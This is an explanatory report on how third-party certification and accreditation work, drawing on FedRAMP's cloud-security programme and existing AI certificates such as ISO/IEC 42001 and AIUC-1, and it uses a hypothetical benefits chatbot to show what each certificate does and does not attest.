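# Third-party certification of AI system safety

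## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

In third-party certification of AI safety, an outside organisation, the assessor, examines an AI system against written requirements. If the system meets them, a certifying body issues a certificate that buyers and regulators can rely on instead of examining the system themselves. Another body, the accreditor, checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. This arrangement is much older than AI and is also used in other fields. A2LA, an American accreditor, runs programmes for laboratories that deal with Bluetooth devices, hemp and putting greens.

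An imaginary public benefits agency wants to buy a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. A software company, the provider, has built the chatbot on a large language model that it rents from an AI developer, and has connected the model to the agency's published rules. Claimants ask in English or Spanish whether they qualify for a benefit, which documents they must send, and by what date. Caseworkers still decide all claims, but if the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, that person may never apply, and no caseworker will see the mistake. None of the agency's few IT staff has ever tested a language model. Its managers would like to rely on someone else's examination, and they need to know who the examiner is and what was examined.

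### First, second and third parties

The vocabulary of certification comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards for assessors. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms and classifies assessments by who performs them (ISO/IEC, 2020).

The provider carries out a first-party assessment when it tests its own chatbot. The assessment is still first-party if the provider hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. If the agency tries out the chatbot before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the agency has a "user interest" in the product. According to ISO/IEC, second parties also include central government purchasing offices and regulators who apply consumer-protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

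Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the assessment's outcome. A laboratory free from the software company's control or authority could still favour a particular result.

### From a test to a certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for any activity, including certification, that shows whether or not something meets stated requirements. The requirements must exist before the assessment starts. "The chatbot must be safe" is a poor requirement because two competent assessors could interpret it differently.

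An assessor of the benefits chatbot would first choose the version to examine and collect a sample of questions. The assessor would then gather evidence, for which ISO/IEC distinguish several methods. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as putting the questions to the chatbot and counting the wrong answers. Inspection means examining the thing and judging whether it conforms, and the judgement may rest on professional opinion where the requirement is general. An audit, often of a management system, collects information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed in advance. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it is enough, and issues a statement.

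What the statement is called depends on who issues it and what it is about. A provider's statement about its own product is a declaration. A third party's statement about a product, process, organisation or person is a certification. A third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work is an accreditation. A test report contains results, but someone must still decide whether those results meet the requirement, so even an excellent laboratory's report is not a certificate.

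Each kind of body has its own standard.

| Kind of body | Its work | Standard for the body | Possible work on the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Measures characteristics by a set procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 | Put sample questions and count wrong answers |
| Inspection body | Examines an item and judges whether it conforms | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine settings and access rights |
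| Management-system certifier | Audits and certifies how an organisation runs itself | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certify how the provider manages AI risks |
| Product certifier | Certifies products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify a named version of the chatbot |
| Validation and verification body | Confirms claims | ISO/IEC 17029 | Confirm an error rate that the provider has published |
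| Accreditation body | Assesses and accredits the bodies above | ISO/IEC 17011 | Check that the laboratory is competent to test chatbots |

These standards set requirements for the examiners, not for a product such as a chatbot. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC apply the same standards to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), and prefer ISO/IEC 17065 when a third party assesses a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

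Two of the standards are changing, so a buyer who reads an accreditation should check the edition. In March 2026, ISO (2026) replaced the inspection standard with an edition that has two categories of independence instead of three. According to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditor UKAS, inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to the new text. The product-certification standard is also under revision, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) took comments on a final draft until 28 October 2026.

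### Who decides what

A scheme is the set of rules for one certification programme. It covers what assessors may examine, which requirements apply and which methods to use. The scheme owner, which can be a public authority, a trade association or an assessment body, writes and maintains these rules. For the benefits chatbot, the scheme owner would decide what counts as a wrong answer, how many questions an assessor must ask and what error rate is tolerable.

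Those choices are partly political. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics, companies and auditors, criticises early AI management standards for covering how organisations make decisions without specifying whether the aim is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to set the aim because standards committees lack the democratic standing to do it. Certification also requires more than a clear aim. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) uses fairness as an example. If a law requires AI systems to be fair, someone must still develop a standard for fairness, a procedure for assessing it and tools for measuring it before a certifier has anything firm to apply.

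The accreditor decides whether an assessor is fit to do a specified kind of work, but does not examine the chatbot itself. Its authority can come from government, contracts, the scheme owner or market acceptance. The assessor applies the scheme's methods and reaches findings, and the certifier decides whether those findings satisfy the requirements.

The same organisation often assesses and certifies a system, but different organisations can do each. In FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which certifies the security of cloud services for US federal agencies, private assessors examine the service and the government issues the certificate. A2LA therefore accredits those assessors as inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020, not as product certifiers. ISO explains in *Conformity assessment* that it does not certify anything itself and refers applicants to outside certification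 bodies.

The provider decides whether to apply for certification, and which version and uses of its product to submit. The buyer has to decide whether the certificate covers what the buyer needs to know. CEN-CENELEC arrange the chain in five levels. Level 1 covers the rules for accreditors, levels 2 to 4 cover the rules for assessors and schemes, and level 5 covers the requirements on the AI system itself. The provider has to meet only level 5, but the buyer depends on all five. For example, if the accreditor never asked whether the laboratory could recognise a wrong answer about benefits law, the chatbot's certificate is worth less, even if everyone else acted honestly.

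### A certificate is not an authorisation

An authorisation is an official's decision to accept the risk of using a system. The official may rely on a certificate, but certification is a separate act by a different person.

The US government learned how easily people confuse certification with permission to operate a system. FedRAMP used to call its approvals "authorizations", the word agencies use for that permission. In a request for comment on new labels, FedRAMP explained that cloud companies often took its approval as permission to sell to any agency for immediate use. Federal employees often believed they could use any "authorized" service without their agency's oversight, and some agency security officials adopted services without reading the assessment. The programme's 2026 rules therefore use the term "FedRAMP certification" and leave "authorization to operate" to the agencies, according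 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

Responsibility is now explicitly divided between FedRAMP, which certifies the cloud service, and an agency official, who accepts the risk of the agency's particular use of it, including the data, the configuration and the connections to other systems. A White House budget office circular, cited in FedRAMP's *Agency authorization path*, requires each agency to authorise its systems individually and explicitly accept the risk.

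A certificate for the benefits chatbot might record that its error rate stayed below a stated limit in testing. An agency official would still have to decide whether that limit is strict enough for people who may depend on the money, and whether claimants who doubt an answer can reach a human being. The certificate also does not shift the legal risk by itself, since ISO/IEC note that the assurance in such a statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

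### What exactly the certificate covers

"Certified AI" can describe at least four different things, and all four are present in the benefits example.

An assessor might certify the software company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it handles AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard for this. The assessor might instead certify a development process, such as how the company tests each release, or the language model, which belongs to another company and has many other uses. Or it might certify the deployed system, in which the model works with a particular set of instructions and benefit rules to answer a particular group of claimants.

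A certificate for a company's management system, a model or a deployed system is weak evidence about the other two. A company with an excellent management system can release a benefits chatbot that quotes last year's income limits. A model that did well in general tests can fail once the provider connects it to a badly organised set of rules. A certificate for a system deployed at one agency does not carry over to another agency with different benefits and claimants.

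The Schwartz Reisman group reports that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. It also points out that there is no agreement on who is responsible for which part of a layered AI system, so an assessor checking a claim about the chatbot may not know whether to ask the software company or the model's developer.

Certificates for processes still have value. CEN-CENELEC describe how European medical-device assessors came to insist on examining the manufacturer's whole quality system when a device contained software. The assessors reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checking the finished product gave too little assurance, and they had to examine how the manufacturer developed the software and monitored it after sale. The argument applies at least as strongly to chatbots. But it supports using evidence about process alongside evidence about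 the product, not instead of it. A benefits agency that knows only that its supplier is well run still does not know how often the chatbot misinforms people. The Schwartz Reisman group likewise asks for certificates that combine both kinds of evidence.

A certificate's scope defines what it covers and what it leaves out. For an AI system, a useful scope names the version, configuration, uses and risks that the assessor examined. The issuer can set conditions for keeping the certificate valid, repeat some of the checks, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

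### Controls and behavioural claims

Some requirements are controls, which are safeguards or procedures that an organisation puts in place. Others are behavioural claims, which are testable statements about what a system does or does not do under stated conditions.

The provider of the benefits chatbot might allow only two named employees to change the chatbot's instructions and have the system log every change. To check this control, an assessor can read the list of permissions, try to edit the instructions from a third account, and look for the attempt in the log.

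The agency would instead want a certificate for a claim about the chatbot's behaviour. The claim might be that, when a person who qualifies for a benefit accurately describes their circumstances in English or Spanish, the chatbot wrongly says they do not qualify in at most one in a thousand conversations. A list of permissions cannot show whether this is true. The assessor needs realistic conversations, correct answers from someone who knows benefits law, and a count of how often the chatbot makes this error.

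Facts about a system's controls and facts about its behaviour can be closely related. Suppose the provider adds a filter that withholds any reply about eligibility that doesn't cite a rule. Whether the filter exists and is switched on is a fact about a control, while the number of wrong replies that still reach claimants is a fact about behaviour. That number could stay high even if the filter works exactly as documented, because a reply can cite a rule and still get it wrong.

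### Three words with two meanings

ISO and FedRAMP both speak of certification, verification and validation, and mean different things by them.

In ISO's usage, certification comes from a third party. FedRAMP is part of the government and works for government users, so under ISO's definitions it looks more like a second party, and ISO/IEC 17000 has no special name for a second party's statements. From here on, "certification" means a formal statement, made after an assessment, that requirements are met, whether a private body or the government issues it.

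ISO/IEC treats verification and validation as ways of confirming claims. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, for example that a chatbot's error rate last quarter was one in two thousand. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, for example that the rate will stay below one in a thousand at a particular agency. FedRAMP (2026) adapts both concepts to security measures. Its verification confirms that the provider has fulfilled the required practices, and its validation confirms that the measures suit their purpose and support the security outcome the programme expects.

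This report uses "verify" and "validate" in FedRAMP's sense from here on. Verifying the control on the chatbot's instructions means checking that the provider has limited editing rights to two people, as its documents state. Validating it means checking that the limit actually stops anyone else from editing them.

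## How do accredited assessors certify cloud services for the US government?

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software that runs in another company's data centres. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, began requiring agencies to move their IT to the cloud where feasible. Agencies that did so put their data on machines they did not control, so they had to find out how well the company protected it. At first each agency vetted each service separately. Agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal security requirements differently, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

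The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that many agencies could rely on a single examination of a cloud service. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, lists the programme's goals as adequate safeguards, less duplicated work, and faster and cheaper purchasing. These goals can conflict. Spending another three months reviewing a doubtful service may improve security, but it also delays the purchase.

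### Types and classes of certification

In June 2026, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which replaced much of its earlier guidance. Providers can currently apply for either of two types of certification, Rev5 or 20x. Rev5, the older type, takes its requirements from the fifth revision of a catalogue of security controls kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 20x type, which FedRAMP launched in 2025, requires providers to demonstrate security outcomes called Key Security Indicators, largely through automated checks. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the end date for new Rev5 applications. Providers that already hold a Rev5 certification must adopt the new rules by 1 January 2027.

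The rules also replace the Low, Moderate and High impact levels with four classes. The old levels described how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do to an agency's operations, its assets or individuals.

| Class | Former level | Harm that the former level allowed for | Outside assessment by a FedRAMP assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new, transitional) | Not applicable | Optional |
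| B | Low | Limited | Required |
| C | Moderate | Serious | Required |
| D | High | Severe or catastrophic | Required |

Class A is for providers that plan to move to a higher class. They can use a recent result from another security framework, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, which many commercial software companies already have.

A higher class may not mean a safer service, despite what the table suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the classes as levels of security that the service will provide. But the consultancy Elevate Consult, in *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, its summary of FedRAMP's notices, interprets the assessment baselines as indicating how deep and complex the provider's information is. On this interpretation, agencies should not treat the baselines as a judgment of the system's overall security.

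### One service's route to a certificate

Perplexity, which sells AI-based web search, was the first company to complete the full 20x process for Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The assessor was 360 Advanced, a cybersecurity and compliance firm in Florida (360 Advanced, 2026).

A provider on this route first obtains a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public website where agencies look for cloud services. It then prepares a certification package. FedRAMP (2026) requires the package to describe the service and explain, for each requirement, what the provider did, how it checked the result and what the assessor found. Much of this must be machine-readable. The provider must have checked the whole package against the running service within the previous seven days.

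The provider hires and pays the assessor, who examines the service against every applicable rule. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment plan and report. The assessor now writes a short summary for each requirement and an overall summary that includes any failures and unresolved disputes. The provider adds these summaries to the package, and the assessor checks that the provider has not changed their meaning.

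The assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies. If it is older, but no more than nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed since. Providers must submit their own applications. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a client's behalf, which caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service. It opened 20x applications for Class C on 31 August 2026. Perplexity's Marketplace entry has a status date of 28 October, about eight weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The entry also lists three authorisations. Each agency that wants the service must still authorise its own use.

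On the older route, a sponsoring agency first reviews and authorises the service, then sends FedRAMP a signed letter, and FedRAMP then certifies the service. The agency may therefore have been using the service for some time before FedRAMP finishes its review.

The provider of a Class B, C or D service must commission an outside assessment at least once a year. For 20x, each assessment covers all the Key Security Indicators, which the provider also checks automatically between assessments. For Rev5, assessors check a set list of controls every year and all controls within three years, and they must recheck any control that failed the previous assessment.

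Perplexity's certificate covers how the company protects federal data, not how often the search tool gives a wrong answer.

### The firewall example

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains verification and validation using the example of a firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted network traffic. Suppose a provider's documents state that firewall rules block certain traffic. To verify this, the provider confirms that the rules are in place and gives the assessor the evidence, preferably by showing how its systems install the firewall settings from a single authoritative source. To validate it, the provider confirms that the firewall is blocking the traffic, for example with figures on how much it stopped and how much it let through.

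The assessor must then make both checks independently. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". In a plain-language guide, it explains that documents help assessors decide what to inspect but cannot prove that a measure exists or works. Assessors should test results, watch live processes, and trace important claims to reliable sources. They should also ask the provider's engineers how the system might fail, then test their answers. Where a full check is impossible or would add little, they may use a representative sample.

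FedRAMP already requires evidence that security controls have their intended effects, so AI certification would not be the first to require real testing as well as paperwork. The firewall is an easy case, though, because its intended effect is clear. The provider has listed the traffic to be blocked, an assessor can send some of it, and two competent assessors will agree on whether it got through.

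### How a firm becomes an assessor

FedRAMP used to call its assessors third-party assessment organisations, or 3PAOs. The 2026 rules replace that name with "independent assessor", but older documents still use 3PAO. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* gives two reasons for relying on private firms: their number can grow with demand, and the cloud provider pays for the initial assessment instead of the taxpayer. This also makes assessors depend on their clients for income, a problem documented in other industries.

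According to FedRAMP's *3PAO Program Description*, a government board of experts judged these firms' applications in the programme's early days, using the 1998 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A2LA now does this vetting. In a draft guide to recognition, FedRAMP advises firms to expect at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity programme. During that time A2LA assesses the technical competence of a firm's staff and the firm's compliance with the current ISO/IEC 17020 and with R311, a set of FedRAMP-specific requirements. If A2LA recommends the firm, FedRAMP decides whether to recognise it. Only recognised firms can carry out assessments for Classes B to D.

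R311 also governs who may work on an assessment. A team normally has three members, but A2LA explained in 2023 that two are enough for some smaller jobs. Under revisions FedRAMP later proposed, every team would need a senior assessor with at least five years' experience and two professional certificates, who would sign off the others' work. The penetration tester, who tries to break into the service as an attacker would, would need two years' experience and one certificate. Junior assessors would no longer need a certificate, and annual training for all staff would fall from 32 hours to 24, because firms had complained about the cost.

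Staff also take practical tests at the Baltimore Cyber Range, a training network. Senior and junior assessors already had to pass one, and FedRAMP proposed adding another for penetration testers. After a multiple-choice paper, candidates examine a network of Windows and Linux machines, find its security faults, match them to the controls they breach and write up the evidence. Each test covers five controls. Of the conditions for becoming an assessor, these tests come closest to measuring whether a person can find faults, because years of experience and training hours are only indirect signs of that ability.

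To keep its status under the recognition rules of FedRAMP (2026), a recognised firm needs a favourable surveillance assessment from A2LA every year and a favourable full reassessment at least every two years. It must also complete at least two assessments of its own every two years. If A2LA finds a fault, the firm has 75 days to correct it. After that, the Marketplace marks the firm as "In Remediation" and the firm must send FedRAMP a corrective action plan. If A2LA reports that the firm's accreditation has lapsed, FedRAMP removes its recognition immediately.

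Other rules protect the firm's independence. The firm may not assess a cloud service within two years of advising on that service, although FedRAMP can make exceptions for pilots. It must report any foreign interest, influence or control every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. During an assessment it may suggest improvements to the provider unless this is likely to compromise its objectivity, which leaves the firm to judge when advice becomes consulting.

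FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan from a firm whose work is poor, and can revoke its recognition. The firm can regain recognition after a first revocation if it meets A2LA's conditions, but a second revocation is permanent.

### Cost, speed and output

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had averaged fewer than 50 a year over the previous five. More than 75 services that agencies had already authorised were waiting for its review. Authorisations took over a year on average, according to GSA (2025).

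Authorisations then sped up sharply. FedRAMP authorised 49 providers in fiscal 2024, as FedScoop reported, and 114 services in fiscal 2025 by July. In September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cleared the Rev5 backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. GSA estimated that the whole authorisation process now took about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Shortly before the 2026 rules came out, MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* reported 502 authorised services and 75 in progress. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wants thousands within a few years.

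These figures measure output, but they don't measure whether assessors catch more or fewer weaknesses than before. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left after staff cuts, and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told its reporters that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight and accountability. Automation could explain some of the gain in speed, since a reviewer can get through machine-readable evidence faster than hundreds of pages of prose. Less thorough reviews could also explain some of it.

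Nobody knows exactly what an authorisation costs. GAO questioned six agencies and 13 providers about services they had put through the older process between 2020 and 2022. The agencies' estimates for sponsoring one service ranged from about $12,000 to $706,000, and most were between $69,000 and $400,000. Eight providers gave estimates of $300,000 to $3.7 million. The respondents counted different costs. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small company's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Reducing costs was one of the reasons for creating FedRAMP, but GAO concluded that without consistent data OMB could not tell whether it was doing so.

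The best argument for these costs is that agencies share the results. In April 2023, the 24 largest agencies were using the 300 authorised services under 1,478 authorisations, or about five per service. Without FedRAMP, each authorisation might have needed its own full security review. Agencies save less than this suggests because each still has to review the package, and nine reported also using services outside the programme.

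### Complaints about assessment quality

Two providers told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one added that an assessment firm's interpretation could significantly raise the provider's costs. GAO cautions that its small sample does not represent all providers. FedRAMP had already responded with new mandatory training in August 2023 and planned to start checking whether assessment teams had qualified staff.

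When FedRAMP proposed the new staff requirements, it complained that assessors' documents persistently fell short on quality and on the accuracy and completeness of testing, so packages had to be resubmitted. The firms answered that training junior staff was expensive. FedRAMP tried to satisfy both sides by proposing more training on the subjects where mistakes were common and fewer formal requirements elsewhere.

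The best-documented failure involves Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its online office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. An outside assessor examined GCC High, and the Justice Department authorised it in early 2020. When FedRAMP's reviewers received the package that April, they asked for diagrams showing how data moved through the system and where it was encrypted. They offered to start with the email service alone, but never received diagrams as detailed as they wanted. FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

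A new team reopened the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. It examined two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and fixed them. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Several agencies depended on the product by then, and the team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect them.

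A former FedRAMP reviewer recalled that in 2020 Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms that Microsoft hired, privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in an official report. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective action plan because it wanted the firm to push Microsoft harder.

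The companies dispute much of this. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It disagreed with the corrective action but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire did not answer questions. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and knew of no private warnings. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, conceded that the diagrams had always lacked something, but said this was because there was no standard for drawing them. Members of the review team countered that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same level of detail. GSA says an assessor with such concerns should record them as a formal finding so that the provider can fix the problem.

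Bergin also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should either accept their findings or take up its objections with them. This is reasonable, since accreditation has little value if the government must redo every assessment. But the argument depends on the assessor's report containing everything the assessor knows. If the reviewer's account is right, FedRAMP would have been accepting a conclusion about which the assessor had serious doubts that it kept out of its official recommendation.

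The case is strong evidence that FedRAMP certified GCC High without information its own reviewers considered essential, but much weaker evidence that the product was unsafe. The Chinese break-in that alarmed the White House in 2023 affected GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had also authorised.

The dispute also exposed a disagreement about FedRAMP's purpose. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House expected FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews and validate providers' security claims. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Microsoft also stresses, in its account of the review, that agencies make the final decision to accept risk. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but many agencies lack the staff to study a long security package. Five of the six agencies that GAO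 questioned were short of the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorisation.

Assessors also depend on what the provider lets them see. Federal prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which has said it reported the matter to the government itself.

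### What the model assumes

Accreditation can show that a firm is qualified to do a job if people already agree on what the job involves. In cloud security, they mostly do. NIST's catalogue describes the controls, and a companion volume gives procedures for assessing them. Even so, FedRAMP and Microsoft argued for three years about how detailed a diagram should be, and A2LA's checks on assessors could not have settled that dispute.

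This certification model also needs test methods that give stable results. A firewall that blocks a kind of traffic on Monday should still block it on Tuesday unless someone has changed the configuration or the equipment has failed. Another assessor can therefore reproduce the result, and A2LA can judge whether the assessor's firm tested correctly.

Finally, assessors have to recognise failures. The Baltimore exercise can test this because the examiners know the network's faults and can mark the candidate's answers against them. To set a similar exercise for assessors of the benefits chatbot, an accreditor would need conversations in which experts in benefits law had already agreed which answers were wrong.

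## What do existing AI certificates attest?

The provider of the benefits chatbot may already have AI certificates to show its buyer. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human intervention.) Each of the three is based on an outside assessment, but the assessors examined different things. A buyer can compare such documents by asking what was examined, against which criteria, by whom, and whether anyone tested the system's outputs.

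### ISO/IEC 42001: the company

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. A company must assign responsibilities, assess and address the risks of its AI, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. It must also consider how its systems could harm individuals and society, as the British testing firm Advai (2025) explains. An annex lists 38 controls. The company decides which apply and must justify leaving any out.

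An assessor visiting the chatbot's provider would read the risk assessment, find out who approved it, and look for records showing that the company tests each release as its procedures require. Suppose those records show that the chatbot wrongly turns away one qualifying claimant in 50. The assessor would check that the company noticed this and dealt with it under its own rules. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on such errors, and the assessor would not question the chatbot to check the figure. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems.

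ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers, adding requirements for auditing AI management systems to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. Advai reported its release in June 2025. The earliest accredited certificates predate these common rules on what certifiers must know about AI, since the American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba.

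The main strength of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is that separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifiers and audit the companies. The British certifier BSI, for example, has accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Accounting firms are entering the market too. Aprio gained its accreditation in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

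### AIUC-1: the agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the benefits agency wants, because certification includes testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, owns the standard. According to Fortune (2025), the company aims to build the insurance, audits and certification that businesses need before they adopt AI agents.

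The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Some require evidence about behaviour. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests every three months for harmful, out-of-scope and invented outputs. Other controls are less demanding. For example, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against the use of an agent in cyber-attacks. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to find out what testing took place.

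Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against the standard, describes the certification process. AIUC's own staff first help the company fix gaps in its policies, working practices and technology. AIUC then tests the agent in production. It tries prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, and checks for leaked data, unsafe use of tools, invented facts and harmful answers. Finally, an audit firm such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba says the auditors also review code, configuration and logs. CompliancePoint estimates that a company that already manages its AI well may finish in five to ten weeks.

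KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate for an agent called aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. These tests provide far more evidence about behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. To interpret the results, a buyer would need to know how many of the tests dealt with each kind of failure, how many the agent failed, and what counted as major. A KPMG official conceded that the certificate gives no "immunity from risks".

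Tests like these could well reveal that a claimant can trick the benefits chatbot into disclosing someone else's data. They would catch wrong answers about eligibility only if the testers asked about eligibility and knew benefits law. An agent that passes a general test for invented facts can still quote an income limit correctly and then misapply it.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data. He recommends that buyers check the model version and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

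### Who stands behind AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, several organisations divide up the comparable tasks. FedRAMP bars firms from assessing services they recently advised on, whereas AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests the result. The audit firm Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. This protects the audit's independence, but AIUC still supplies the evidence about the agent's behaviour.

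AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since the company would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Zeltser reports this argument and compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. The founders' argument depends on who pays the claims. The security company Mindgard says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns a commission while a partner insurer is liable. If so, AIUC would lose business and reputation after a run of claims, but the partner would bear the losses. The partner would then have the strongest interest in rigorous tests, although AIUC conducts them.

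AIUC-1 has nevertheless gained support quickly. In June 2026 the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added the certificate to STAR, its public registry of providers. KPMG says it joined the AIUC-1 consortium, a group of security executives, when it announced its own certificate.

The most important endorsement came on 19 October 2026 from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, licensed independent accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period of months. The benefits agency could learn from it whether the provider restricts access to claimants' data, but not whether the chatbot's answers are accurate. The new joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1,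 according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

The AICPA and AIUC call their certification the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, with full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, so the SOC 2 part of the pairing may change soon after the launch. The partnership brings in a licensed profession with long-established independence rules, but whether it also makes the behavioural evidence more independent depends on who will run the technical tests.

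### AI Verify: tests without a certificate

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a testing framework, in 2022 and released the software for anyone to use in 2023. A company answers questions about its processes under 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and runs technical tests on its model for fairness, explainability and robustness. The original tests suit models that classify or predict from tables and images, so they would be of little use for a chatbot. The assessment is first-party because the company runs the tests itself. The company gets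 a report without a pass mark, and AI Verify's owners state that it does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside firms that specialised in testing. The firms tested working applications instead of the underlying language models. The pilot produced methods and experience but issued no certificates. Its report, published that May, advised testers to start from the risks of the particular use, expect to create their own test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and take care when using one language model to grade another. An assessor of the benefits chatbot would probably have to create test data, because a ready-made set of claimants' questions in Spanish, with answers checked against the agency's rules, is unlikely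 to exist.

| Scheme | What someone examines | Criteria | Who does it | Tests of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | Management requirements and the controls that apply | Accredited certifier | Not by the certifier |
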